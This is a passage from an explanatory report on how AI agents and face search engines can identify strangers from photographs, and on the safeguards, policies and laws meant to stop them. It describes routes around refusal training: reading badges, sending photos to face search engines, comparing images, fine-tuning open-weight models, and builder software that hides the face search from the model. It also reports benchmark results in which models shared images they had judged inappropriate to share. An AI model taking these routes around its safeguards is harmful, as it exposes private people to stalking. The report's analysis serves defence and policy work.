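Later documents include less about this behaviour. The image tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) cover hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content, but not the identification of people. OpenAI may still train its models to refuse such requests, but the card gives no score for it. OpenAI reports that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. The improvement extends to longer sequences of steps, so it may help with agents. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes updated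 tests for tracking and surveillance over several turns of conversation. Sonnet 5 performed about as well overall as its predecessor, but tended to raise concerns earlier about the purpose of a request. Neither company's result specifically measures how often a model refuses to name strangers.

Some developers don't let their models name anyone in images. According to AWS's *Image understanding limitations*, Amazon's Nova models will refuse to identify or name people in images, documents or videos. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, also says that Claude "cannot be used to name people in images". Such a broad rule is easy to explain, but it also prevents a model from telling a student who is in a historical photograph, or telling a blind reader which minister appears in a news picture.

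A broad rule can also fail in the middle of a longer task, because a model trained to refuse can still recognise people and act on the result. In the earlier film-poster example, Claude recognised the actor while working on a question about a film, although the poster offered clues.

### What the usage policies forbid

A company's usage policy sets out what customers may do with its models. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits collecting biometric data without permission, including through facial recognition, and tracking people without their consent. It also prohibits unmasking anonymous people or compiling dossiers on individuals in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. The surveillance rules exempt journalism unless it serves one of the prohibited purposes.

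A companion page, Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, is stricter. It bars users from having agents use "facial recognition or biometric identification software or websites", with no exception for journalists. The page's examples are meant to illustrate the main policy, so that policy's exemption for journalists may still apply, but a fact-checker who wanted an agent to search PimEyes could not be sure.

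OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit creating facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, and real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces. Both practices are close to the passenger's, but neither prohibition clearly applies, because the passenger has only one photograph and a search at home that evening would hardly be in real time. A broader clause prohibits aggregating or distributing people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation, though it is debatable whether that covers a name and an employer from a public staff page.

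These policies mostly give a company grounds to act against an account. Anthropic monitors use of its products and may warn users, slow their access or suspend them. It also holds users responsible for whatever their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems, so a user cannot avoid the rules by arguing that the agent chose to open a face search engine. However, the user still has any name the agent gave before the account was suspended.

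### Why a rule about faces can miss the search

A rule against recognising faces covers only one step, and an agent may name someone without taking that step, with the same consequence for the person named. If the train photograph shows the nurse's work badge or her running club's shirt, the agent can start from the writing and ignore her face. If the agent has a face search engine, the engine recognises her face and the agent only reads web pages.

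In an informal 2026 test on a few public figures, a Claude model that refused to recognise faces sometimes worked out who people were from other details and web searches. The sample was tiny, but the result is plausible, because training a model to refuse the question "Who is this?" does not necessarily teach it to avoid every series of steps that leads to the answer.

Comparing two photographs is another gap in the safeguards. Anthropic's guide for developers recommends sending Claude several images to compare them, on the same page that rules out naming people. Most comparisons are harmless, such as between two versions of a floor plan, but an agent can also compare a stranger's photograph with a portrait whose caption gives a name. In the test of difficult face pairs described earlier, which didn't require naming anyone, GPT-4o seldom refused to compare the faces.

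A developer could instead forbid the agent from helping to connect a private individual in a picture with a name, whatever clues it uses. This closes the gaps but, read strictly, forbids much more, such as reading out a name badge or finding the photographer's caption for a wedding picture. The developer would need exceptions, and each would require the agent to judge the situation.

### Checking a request before the search

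Before each image search, an agent can check what kind of answer the user wants. It can often tell this even though, as the previous section explained, it usually cannot tell whether the user is a journalist or a stalker. Someone who photographs a lamp probably wants to know where to buy it, while someone who crops a picture to one woman's face and asks for other pictures of her is probably trying to identify her. The agent can allow the first search and stop the second without knowing why the user wants to identify her.

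A more permissive check would allow searches for people in public roles. But the agent may have to identify someone to determine whether they have a public role. It could check the picture for signs of one, such as a lectern, a stage or a press logo. These signs are imperfect, since a private person may ask a question at a public meeting and a minister may be photographed on a train.

An agent could also search first and decide afterwards whether to give the name. That would allow more legitimate questions, but it relies on the agent to keep a secret, which agents often failed to do in the experiment with anonymous interviews.

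Developers already make agents pause before some actions. OpenAI trains its models to ask the user for confirmation before financial transactions and important messages, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 and 0.99 on tests of these two behaviours. Confirmation protects a user from an agent's mistake, but it would do little for the nurse because the passenger would confirm.

### Withholding tools and blocking sites

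A company can give its agent text search and ordinary image search but leave out face search. Users cannot add the missing tool by rewording a request, so leaving it out is more dependable than refusal training, at least for agents that can use only a fixed set of tools.

An agent with a web browser is harder to restrict because it can open a face search engine like any other website. The company can add a blocklist of sites that the software will not open even if the model requests them, but this covers only the services that the list's maintainers know about. An allowlist, which limits the agent to approved sites, is more thorough but makes a general research agent much less useful.

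For deep research, an agent launched in February 2025 to carry out long web investigations, OpenAI updated its rules on personal data, created new training examples and tests, and added a blocklist to the system around the model. It took these steps because, according to its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), details such as a telephone number, a hobby and a relative's name may reveal little separately but a great deal together. The card does not specify which sites or terms are on the blocklist. OpenAI also monitors use for abuse.

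OpenAI also prevented its deep research agent from opening arbitrary web addresses or constructing its own, so that a malicious page could not trick the agent into sending a user's secrets elsewhere. The same kind of control could keep an agent from sending a stranger's photograph to a face search engine.

OpenAI tested its privacy measures with 200 computer-generated prompts and 55 handwritten ones, which is enough to reveal a common failure but not a rare one. A model that passed all 55 handwritten tests could plausibly still fail about 5 per cent of the time. If it passed all 255, the highest plausible failure rate would be about 1.2 per cent, provided that the prompts resembled what users really ask.

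Blocking face search also blocks its beneficial uses. The agent could not help a woman look for intimate pictures of herself or help a reporter identify a soldier. One solution is to give approved users wider access. Anthropic has verification programmes for some work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI grants exceptions to partners case by case, and its published example is government security work. Anyone running a similar programme for newsrooms would have to decide who counts as a journalist, and an approved user could still abuse the access, as the police officer in Evansville did.

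### Limiting what an agent compiles

A developer can also limit how much an agent reports about one person. For example, OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for a private person's home address, even if the address is online. Such a rule would have kept I-XRAY from returning addresses and relatives' names, and would have reduced what the agents in the profiling experiment collected about computer scientists.

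This limit comes too late to keep the nurse anonymous, and her name and workplace alone are enough for someone to wait outside the clinic. But it would make it harder to go on to find her home, which may be the more dangerous step.

It makes more sense to limit the kinds of information an agent may collect about a person than the number of facts. A useful biography of a scientist may contain a hundred facts, while a single address can endanger someone who has fled a violent partner. Makers could set stricter limits on addresses, daily routines and family members than on publications and job titles. This would still obstruct some reasonable requests, such as finding the address of a relative who has died or checking a landlord's history.

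### Knowing a norm and following it

Several of these measures depend on the model's judgement about privacy. *MPCI-Bench* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tests whether models act on that judgement. It uses Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity and contains 1,026 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair involve the same image, but sharing it is appropriate in only one of them. For example, a photographer may send a picture of someone in traditional dress at a festival to a cultural archive, but not to an employer who is screening that person for a job.

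Wang and Zhang first asked each model whether sharing would be appropriate. Then they gave it the same situation as a task, with simulated email, messaging and file storage, and recorded what it did. The first column below follows from the accuracy, precision and recall that they published:

| Model | Inappropriate cases it recognised | Inappropriate cases in which it disclosed the image anyway | Appropriate cases in which it shared the image |
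|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | about 85% | 91.6% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | about 90% | 90.4% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5 | about 84% | 56.9% | 92.0% |

GPT-4o was the best of the three at recognising inappropriate cases, yet it disclosed the image in nine out of ten of them, evidently treating the task as a reason to share. Disclosure usually meant attaching the image to a message, but the count also includes messages that described it. GPT-4o helped to create the cases and judged the results, so its own errors may partly affect the exact percentages, but they are unlikely to explain so large a gap between recognising inappropriate cases and withholding the image.

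The researchers then added instructions to two models and measured the effect on both kinds of case:

| Added instruction | Mistral Large 3, wrongly disclosed | Mistral Large 3, rightly shared | Qwen3-VL-8B, wrongly disclosed | Qwen3-VL-8B, rightly shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 97.3% | 80.0% | 92.5% |
| Check the action against privacy norms | 29.6% | 92.0% | 13.1% | 90.4% |
| Inspect the image with a checklist | 62.9% | 90.4% | 76.3% | 90.2% |
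| Use a set format for refusals | 63.5% | 93.3% | 54.8% | 86.4% |
| Reason step by step before acting | 8.6% | 13.4% | 69.1% | 91.0% |

Telling the models to check privacy norms before acting prevented most wrongful disclosures with little downside. Step-by-step reasoning made Mistral Large 3 refuse almost everything but had little effect on Qwen3-VL-8B, so developers cannot assume that an instruction tested on one model will work on another.

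The benchmark is about sharing pictures, not naming the people in them, and its stories specify who is sending the image, who will receive it and why. The passenger's agent would not reliably know any of this, so the same instruction might protect the nurse less well. A safer design would put the check in separate software that must approve each search before it runs, so that the agent could not override the check to finish its task. Wang and Zhang did not test this design.

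### Masking faces before the model receives them

Another approach is to hide faces from the model. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Identity-Decoupled Anonymization for Visual Evidence in Multi-modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, placed an anonymisation step between an image search and the model that reads its results. The system works in four stages:

1. An encoder converts each face into two sets of numbers, one for identity and one for such things as pose, expression, gaze and lighting.
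2. The system discards the identity numbers and chooses replacements based on a gallery of other faces, checking that they differ enough from the original.
3. An image generator draws a new face from the replacement identity and the original pose, expression and lighting.
4. The model receives the altered picture and answers the user's question.

The researchers compared this with blurring. They measured how often face recognition networks could still identify the person, and how often a vision-language model answered questions about the picture correctly:

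| Faces in retrieved pictures | Identified (CelebA) | Correct answers (CelebA) | Identified (LFW) | Correct answers (LFW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99.4% | 88.2% | 98.7% | 84.2% |
| Blurred | 42.1% | 49.3% | 51.2% | 42.8% |
| Replaced | 2.8% | 85.4% | 3.5% | 81.2% |

Blurring left many people identifiable while hiding their gaze and expression. Replacing the face lowered accuracy by only about three percentage points and took 42 milliseconds per picture. When the researchers trained a recognition network on pairs of original and altered CelebA faces, it identified 7.9 per cent of the people with replaced faces and 58.6 per cent of those with blurred ones.

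The loss of accuracy is small only for questions that have nothing to do with identity. An agent asked to sort family photographs by person or to check whether a news picture shows the right politician would fail, because the system deliberately removes the identifying information the agent needs. The replacement could also resemble an uninvolved person by chance, which would be a serious fault if someone later treated the altered picture as evidence.

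An agent can still name a stranger if the system replaces only the faces in search results. When the system sends the passenger's original photograph to a face search engine, the engine can still find the staff page, where the nurse's name appears beside the altered portrait. But the agent can no longer check the match by comparing faces, so this kind of masking could lead to more false accusations.

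Masking the passenger's face before the photograph leaves the agent would be more effective, because the face search engine would receive the wrong face or none. Ordinary image search could still find a lamp or a landmark, and probably other copies of the same picture if the face takes up only a small part of it. The altered face would have to be blank or obviously artificial, because a realistic replacement could match somebody else.

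Names can also appear as text in a picture. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Without Exposing*, developed a method that replaces faces and other sensitive regions, including names, addresses, licence plates and student cards. They tested it on 32,491 images and rewarded results that look natural but no longer contain the original information. Replaced text should therefore be readable but different from the original. This preserves the general sense of the scene, but an agent could report an invented name from a badge as fact. A plain black box over the text would be safer for an agent that looks up names, though it hides more of the scene.

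### Reviewing the whole session

An attempt to identify someone may be visible only across several steps. A user might upload a photograph, ask for similar pictures, have the agent compare two of them and then ask for a summary of a staff page. Each request might pass if checked separately, but a monitor that reviews the whole session can detect that all the requests concern one unknown person.

OpenAI says that with GPT-5.6 it uses automated systems to look for unsafe patterns across conversations that would not be visible at any single moment. It also scans certain conversations as they happen and can block unsafe answers. The timing matters for the nurse. A review the next day might get the passenger's account suspended, but the passenger would already know her name.

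Monitoring every session produces many false alarms when abuse is rare. Suppose that one session in 1,000 is an attempt to name a stranger, and that a monitor detects 90 per cent of these attempts but also flags 1 per cent of other sessions. In a million sessions it would raise 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones:

share of alarms that are correct = 900 ÷ (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8 per cent

Blocking every flagged session would mostly affect people doing something else, such as researching their ancestors or looking for an old classmate. If the monitor flagged only 0.1 per cent of other sessions, 47 per cent of its alarms would be correct. A company could follow the first alarm with a closer automated review and block the search only if the review confirms the alarm. But reviewing whole sessions means the company examines more of its users' photographs and conversations, including those of people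 who have done nothing wrong.

### Open models and agents built by users

All of these measures work best when one company controls both the model and the agent. Many agents combine a company's model with somebody else's software, and others use an open model, also known as an open-weight model. The table shows what remains of each measure in the three situations:

| Measure | Company's own agent | Company's model in a user's agent | Open-weight model in a user's agent |
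|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Remains | Remains | User can train it away |
| Usage policy | Applies | Applies | At most a licence, hard to enforce |
| Withheld tools and blocked sites | Company decides | User decides | User decides |
| Masking | Company decides | User decides | User decides |
| Session review | Covers every step | Covers only what reaches the model | None by the developer |

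In the middle situation, the model's own training is the main protection. OpenAI trains its models to put the company's instructions above those of the software's builder, and the builder's above the end user's, so a builder should not be able to cancel a refusal just by telling the model to ignore it. But the builder's software can run the face search itself and send the model only the text of the resulting pages. The model might then receive what looks like an ordinary request to summarise a staff directory.

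Anyone who has the weights of an open-weight model can change them, and so can undo even its training. Some open models already do well at comparing ordinary face photographs and at searching with images, so the user doesn't have to settle for a weak model.

Safeguards in commercial products are still worth having, because most people will use the assistant they already have rather than build an agent. If it refuses, the passenger may well give up. Someone more determined can build an agent without these safeguards, but it will still need an index of faces. Very few people could assemble one with billions of pictures, so most home-made agents would have to send the nurse's photograph to a company that can refuse to search for it.

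## What can search services, camera makers and lawmakers do?

Without a face search engine's index, an agent would have to compare the train photograph with pictures from all over the web. At one comparison per second, 10 billion pictures would take about 317 years. Restricting the index therefore affects every agent that depends on it, whatever model the agent uses.

The index matters less when a photograph contains other clues, such as a clinic's name on the woman's coat.

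One company's restrictions also do little if users can switch to another. Suppose three face search engines each have a 30 per cent chance of finding a labelled photograph of the nurse. If those chances are independent, there is a 66 per cent chance that at least one engine finds her (1 − 0.7³). That falls to 51 per cent if one engine refuses the search and to 30 per cent if two refuse. In practice the engines crawl many of the same pages, so losing one would probably matter even less. New engines also keep appearing, including one that opened to users worldwide in March 2026, according to EyeMatch AI's *Eyematch.ai Launches Facial Recognition Search Platform* (2026).

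### Checking who is searching

In a letter to PimEyes' owner, Blackburn (2025) quotes the company's terms as stating that "any search pertaining to other individuals is strictly prohibited". PimEyes once advertised searches for anybody's face and added this rule later. ID Tech Wire reported that the company later changed its message to personal privacy. PimEyes still offers the service on its home page to private investigators and security teams, whose work is largely looking for other people.

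A service could enforce the rule by asking for a live selfie and comparing it with the uploaded photograph. Specialised networks do this kind of one-to-one verification well. The passenger's face would not match the nurse's, so the service would refuse the search. If the threshold were set for a false match rate of 0.1 per cent, about one in 1,000 randomly chosen strangers would pass. An agent working alone could not take the selfie.

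Senator Blackburn asked why PimEyes demands identification from people who want to leave its results but not from people who want to search. She was also concerned about alerts, which notify a subscriber when a new photograph of a face appears online. A stalker could use them to keep monitoring someone after a single search. PimEyes' top plan includes 500 alerts, far more than most people would need for their own face.

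Verification would require the service to collect biometric data from all its users, and an abusive partner could force somebody to take the selfie. It would also shut out the fact-checkers and war crimes investigators described earlier, unless the service gave them separate access. PimEyes appears never to have required such a check, so nobody has measured how much abuse it would prevent.

### Limits on volume, and records of use

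PimEyes limits its cheapest plan to 75 searches a day and its middle plan to 125, while its top plan has no limit. The cheapest plan costs 32.90 euros a month, or about 1.5 cents a search if all 75 are used every day. A daily limit would hinder somebody who wanted to name everyone passing through a station, but it doesn't protect the nurse, because the passenger needs only one search.

A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, can slow automated searches. PimEyes advertises that its subscribers don't have to solve them, so the puzzles can protect only its free searches, which don't reveal full web addresses anyway.

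Search services could detect people looking up strangers more reliably by counting the different faces each account uploads than by counting its searches. People looking for their own pictures upload the same face repeatedly, while someone looking up strangers uploads many different ones. A service could compare each account's uploads and suspend an account that had searched for, say, ten different people. This wouldn't require anyone to provide identification, but it would miss a stalker who searches for only one woman.

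Such a check requires the service to keep some record of each search, at least a face template. PimEyes promises to delete uploaded pictures once it has returned the results, which protects users but leaves less evidence of misuse. Keeping the pictures is dangerous too. The ClarityCheck exposure described earlier (Arntz, 2026, *9 million images of people’s faces exposed by reverse lookup service*) could not have happened on that scale if the company had deleted its uploads.

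PimEyes handled about 118,000 searches a day in 2023, according to Malwarebytes' *Face search engine PimEyes stops searches of children’s faces* (2023). If the volume was similar in 2025, the 14,424 enforcement actions the company reported for January to November amount to one for every few thousand searches. That could mean misuse is rare or that PimEyes detects little of it.

Clearview AI's 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union permanently bars it from giving most private companies and individuals in the United States access to its face database. Customers are also bound by its terms as soon as they order or use the product (Clearview AI, 2024). These limits deny the passenger access, but they don't stop an authorised user from abusing the service, as happened in Evansville.

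### Children and blocked countries

In October 2023 PimEyes began to block searches for children's faces, a measure Malwarebytes described as a work in progress. The software has to estimate age from a photograph. It can easily tell a toddler from an adult, but a 17-year-old may look older than a 19-year-old. A strict setting would block searches for many young adults, while a loose one would allow searches for many teenagers, who are more likely than toddlers to attract a stalker.

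A service that blocks searches for children's faces may still keep their pictures in its index, so a search with a photograph of someone at 20 might find a picture of them at 15.

Blocking 27 countries raises a similar problem, because it stops people there from using PimEyes but doesn't remove their photographs from the index. If the nurse lived in one of those countries, a stranger abroad with her picture could still look her up.

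### Removal on request

The Cook County State's Attorney advises people to leave out their name when they ask PimEyes to remove them from its results, since giving it would confirm personal information to a foreign company.

The removal covers only pictures that PimEyes has already indexed, according to TRT World. When the crawler finds a new picture, or the same one at a new address, the person can reappear in search results, so they have to keep applying. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, told CNN that the process "sets people up to fight a losing battle". DeleteMe, which sells removal services, notes in *Is PimEyes Safe* that people who opt out also can't use PimEyes to look for pictures of themselves any more.

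A service could make removal last by keeping the template of everyone who opts out and refusing any search for a matching face. New photographs would then make no difference. But this list would itself be a biometric database, made up of the people who objected to being in one, and it would sometimes block the wrong search:

share of searches wrongly refused ≈ people on the list × false match rate

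With 1 million people on the list and a false match rate of one in 100 million, the service would wrongly refuse about 1 per cent of searches. That seems a small drawback, since wrongly refusing a search may do much less harm than letting someone be found against their will.

An opt-out applies to only one company. FaceCheck.ID has its own removal form, and the nurse would have to find every other service and apply there too. Indicator asked nine services about their ownership and about uploaded images, and only four replied.

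### Deciding not to offer face search

Google has an enormous image index but restricts what Google Lens shows for people. The policy goes back to at least 2011, when Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, said the company had built face recognition and held it back for ethical reasons, according to GZERO Media's *Your face is all over the internet*. The restriction probably protects more people than any opt-out form, because people don't have to apply for it and most users who search for a face never look for a specialised service.

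Google also removes some pictures from its ordinary results. People under 18 can ask Google to remove images of themselves, with exceptions for newsworthy ones. For intimate images, Google offers to remove future duplicates automatically. Both measures leave the picture on the original website, where a face search engine's crawler can still find it.

The nurse would do better to ask her employer to delete her name from beside her portrait. Every search engine that led to the page would then lose the link between her face and her name, at least once stored copies had expired. Her employer is also much easier to ask than a company in Dubai.

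### People-search sites

A stranger who knows someone's name can look for their address on a people-search site, as was done in I-XRAY. These sites mainly cover people in the United States, and most let people ask to be removed.

In 2024 the US organisation Consumer Reports tested seven paid services that ask people-search sites to remove their customers' listings. It followed volunteers' listings on 13 of these sites for four months. The services together removed 35 per cent of the listings, while volunteers who sent the requests themselves got 70 per cent removed. EasyOptOuts was among the best of the paid services, at 65 per cent. Ionescu (2026) describes it as affordable in *EasyOptOuts data removal service review*.

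Even a 70 per cent removal rate leaves most people exposed, because one remaining listing is enough to reveal an address. If someone is listed on ten sites and each independently has a 70 per cent chance of removing the listing, the chance that all ten do so is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. Partial removal still helps against a stranger who checks only one or two sites, but an agent can check all ten in minutes.

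Since January 2026, California residents have been able to send a single deletion request to every data broker registered with the state. Since August, the brokers have had to process new requests at least every 45 days. The law exempts information from public records, which are the source of many addresses.

### Altering photographs to mislead face recognition

People can also try to make their own photographs useless to a face search index. One technique, cloaking, changes a picture's pixels slightly, so that the picture looks almost the same to a person but produces a very different face template.

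In the four-number example from the beginning, the train photograph had the template (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and its similarity score with the staff portrait was 0.50. Suppose the nurse had cloaked the portrait before her employer published it, changing its template to (0.5, −0.7, 0.5, −0.1). The score would be 0.25 − 0.35 + 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.10, the same as for the photograph of a different woman, so the search would probably miss her portrait.

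Researchers at the University of Chicago released the best-known cloaking program, Fawkes, in 2020. In their tests it protected people at least 95 per cent of the time, and it worked against the commercial services they tried, including Microsoft's and Amazon's. In 2021 another program, LowKey, reduced the accuracy of both companies' systems to below 1 per cent.

The protection did not last. In early 2021 the Chicago researchers noticed that Fawkes had become less effective against Microsoft's service and released a stronger version. Later that year Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested both programs in a paper called *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. They found that newer networks could recognise people in pictures cloaked against older ones, even without being trained to resist cloaking. An operator with access to a cloaking program could also train a network to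 ignore its effects.

The nurse can cloak a photograph only once, before publication. A search engine that has stored the photograph can compute a new template with every new network, so the old cloak has to work against all of them. In the example, a newer network might give the cloaked portrait the template (0.9, 0.1, −0.3, 0.3), which would bring the score back to 0.50.

Cloaking also requires control over every labelled picture. If the nurse's employer publishes an ordinary portrait of her, cloaking her holiday photographs doesn't hide that portrait. No systematic test of cloaking against current face search engines appears to be available, so people have little reason to rely on it, although it may still work against a service that uses old software.

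### NameTag

Camera makers became part of this debate through Meta, which makes smart glasses with the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands. In February 2026 The New York Times reported, from internal documents, that Meta was developing a face recognition feature called NameTag for the glasses. Engineers had considered two versions, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026). One would recognise only people connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms, and the other could identify anyone with a public account on a service such as Instagram. More than 70 advocacy groups urged Meta to drop the plan.

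On 4 June WIRED reported that the app connecting the glasses to a phone already contained much of the system. People had installed it on more than 50 million phones, and parts of NameTag had been in it since January. The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026) describes three AI models in the code: one to detect faces, one to crop them and one to turn them into templates. The app would have compared each template with a database on the phone and shown an alert when it recognised somebody. It would also have cropped the faces it did not recognise and stored them in a folder that SAN's *Meta adds facial recognition code for its smart glasses without telling anyone* says was marked "pending".

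The feature was not switched on. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone wrote that it "does not exist", and the company said nothing had shipped to consumers. An update removed nearly all of the code the next day. Engadget's *Meta quietly removes face-recognition code from its smart glasses app* gives the same date. *VICTORY*, a statement from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, credits public pressure for the removal (Quintin and Alajaji, 2026). Meta did not tell WIRED why it had removed the code or whether it had planned to before the report.

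Glasses that match faces only against those stored on a phone, instead of searching the web, can name only the people stored there. If the phone holds templates of the wearer's 500 friends and colleagues, the glasses can remind the wearer of a colleague's name but can't name the nurse.

But keeping the database on the phone doesn't limit whom it contains. At 64 bytes per compressed template, as in the earlier example of a face search engine, a phone could store templates for 10 million people in 640 megabytes. If a company filled the database from public Instagram accounts, the glasses could name many strangers without sending a picture anywhere. Meta said in June that it was not building a central face database. In November, according to am730's *Meta智能眼鏡及Meta AI安全保障機制 防偷拍及保護私隱措施*, Meta said it neither offered nor was developing a way for its glasses to identify strangers. That statement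 doesn't seem to rule out the version limited to people the wearer already knows.

Continuous matching has an accuracy problem of its own, because glasses can check every face that comes into view:

expected false alerts = faces seen × faces stored × false match rate

If the wearer sees 1,000 faces in a day, has 500 stored and the false match rate is one in a million, they would get a false alert about every two days. A template stored in the "pending" folder could also show that the wearer has met the same stranger several times, even if the stranger is never named.

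### Lights, blurring and rules for apps

Manufacturers can try to make people notice a camera. Meta's glasses have a white light that shines during recording, and Meta says the camera stops working if the wearer covers or tampers with the light. But Horne (2026), in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*, mentions modders who physically disable the light. Soares (2026), in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*, cites a study by the German organisation HateAid in which 61 per cent of adults did not correctly recognise the light as a recording signal. The nurse also can't tell from the light whether the wearer is filming the view or looking up her face.

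Another safeguard is to blur faces before a picture reaches the AI assistant. Google says its new glasses, due in shops on 10 December 2026, do this on the wearer's phone. Ordinary photographs and videos are not blurred. Google also bans apps for the glasses from identifying bystanders, but Biometric Update's *Google’s AI glasses raise questions about enforcing biometric privacy protections* found nothing in Google's documentation to show that the operating system enforces the ban once an app has permission to use the camera, or that the blurring covers other companies' apps.

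Meta makes a similar promise about blurring, and a Dutch court is now examining it. On 1 December the consumer association Consumentenbond published tests in which images with clearly recognisable faces reached Meta's servers, as Biometric Update's *Biometric features in smart glasses could trigger AI Act rules* reports. Meta denies processing data unlawfully, and the court expects to rule by 24 December.

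These measures could prevent wearers from naming everyone they look at. They would not affect the passenger, who used a phone.

### European law

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of face images from the internet or security cameras. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the ban covers a system that collects face images without a specific target, uses them for a face recognition database, and does so with the help of AI. The guidelines are not binding, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*.

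PimEyes seems to fit this description closely. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. But *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* reports that Germany had no agency responsible for enforcing the ban until summer 2026, when it gave the job to its Federal Network Agency. The agency can demand documents, inspect the technology and, together with other countries' authorities, order a service off the EU market. The agency would not say whether it had opened a case.

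The German government has also argued for a narrow reading of the ban. Its justice ministry, which wants to let federal police use face search, says the ban does not apply if no AI system collects the images. Under that reading, a conventional crawler could gather the photographs and an AI system could analyse them afterwards. The ban would then cover very little, because web crawlers don't need AI to download pictures.

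The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids the use of biometric data to identify someone unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Publishing a portrait on a staff page does not count as consent to having a face template made from it. The Hamburg data protection authority concluded that PimEyes acts unlawfully, but closed the case after five years because the company, which is based in Dubai, did not answer its letters. Matthias Marx, the security researcher who had complained, is suing the authority to make it reconsider. He argues that the authority could freeze money in Europe, where PimEyes' payment provider has a Dutch branch, or act against the company's owner personally.

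The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activity, and that exemption could cover the passenger. Europe's data protection authorities interpreted it in October to mean that sharing a picture with a friend can be exempt, but publishing it to an unlimited audience is not, nor is professional or political use, according to A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board (EDPB) Releases Smart Glasses Statement* (2026). The GDPR would therefore apply if the passenger posted the nurse's name on a public account. It is less certain whether it would apply if they kept the name to themselves. The Hamburg authority takes the strict view that both Meta and the wearer would have to meet the rules on biometric data if the glasses' face recognition were switched on, according to PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent*.

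Some governments want to regulate the glasses themselves. Norway has temporarily banned them in places such as schools, hospitals and playgrounds, according to Cybernews' *EU privacy watchdog raises concerns over privacy risks of smart glasses*. In November an Irish parliamentary committee recommended prohibiting glasses that can record covertly. Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain asked for a common European approach but not a ban. Britain appears to have no law specific to smart glasses, though its version of the GDPR applies and has a similar household exemption.

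### The fines against Clearview

European regulators have gone further against Clearview AI than against PimEyes, against which no fine appears to be on record:

| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, and €5.2 million more in 2023 for ignoring the order |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

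The fines total a little over 100 million euros. Clearview has refused to pay most of that, according to FacePrivacy AI, a company that sells help with removal. Clearview argues that European law doesn't apply to it because it has no offices or customers in the EU. The regulators reply that it monitors people who live there. A British tribunal accepted a version of Clearview's defence in 2023 and cancelled its British fine, but a higher tribunal ruled in October 2025 that the company falls under British data protection law and sent the case back.

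The fines are large for a company worth an estimated $225 million in early 2024, but they do little to deter Clearview if it expects not to pay. Vlačihová calls the case a test of Europe's means of enforcing the GDPR and says it has gone badly so far. The fines may still have kept Clearview from selling its service in the EU, since a local office or customer would give regulators something to seize.

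### Illinois and the rest of the United States

The United States has no general federal law on face recognition, and the strongest state law is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It requires private companies to inform people and get their written consent before collecting scans of their face geometry. People can sue without waiting for a regulator and recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. A 2024 amendment limits each person to one recovery, rather than one for every scan.

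The law has been effective mostly because people can sue under it. Facebook paid $650 million to settle an Illinois case over software that suggested names for people in users' photographs, and shut the feature down in 2021. Another lawsuit under the law led to the 2022 settlement that ended most private access to Clearview's database.

A second Clearview case shows the limits of such lawsuits. The company did not have enough cash to compensate a nationwide group of people whose faces it had collected. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gave them a 23 per cent stake in Clearview, worth about $51.75 million at the time. They will generally get money only if the company is sold, goes public or earns enough revenue, so the people who objected to the database now benefit if Clearview succeeds.

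New American rules on smart glasses have mostly stalled. In October 2026 California's governor vetoed a bill against secret recording with wearable devices in private areas of businesses, according to Engadget's *Senators are looking into 'serious privacy risks' with Meta's AI glasses*. Two senators sent Meta questions about its glasses the same month. In June, the lower house in Massachusetts unanimously passed a privacy bill that would let people sue companies, but the bill is not yet law.

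### Whom the rules reach

The main laws were written with companies that build databases in mind, and they fit the other participants less well:

| Law | Search service | Maker of the agent | Person who searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on scraping | Yes | Only if it builds an index | No |
| GDPR | Yes | Yes, for the processing it controls | Not for purely household use |
| Illinois biometric law | Yes, with an exception for government contractors | Possibly, if its software scans faces | Possibly, but largely untested |

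The legal position of the agent's maker is the least settled. Under the GDPR, a company that decides how its AI analyses camera images is responsible for that analysis, and the European authorities say it can't rely on the user's household exemption. But a vision-language model compares two photographs without computing a conventional face template. A court would have to decide whether that counts as processing biometric data, or in Illinois as a scan of face geometry. If the agent only reads the pages that a face search engine returns, its maker has an even stronger argument that only the search engine processed biometric data.

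Laws against stalking and harassment can apply whatever technology the passenger used, but usually only after the passenger has begun to follow or threaten the nurse. She would see no trace of the search. That may be one reason the German agency had received only one complaint about PimEyes when netzpolitik.org asked, though it can investigate without one.
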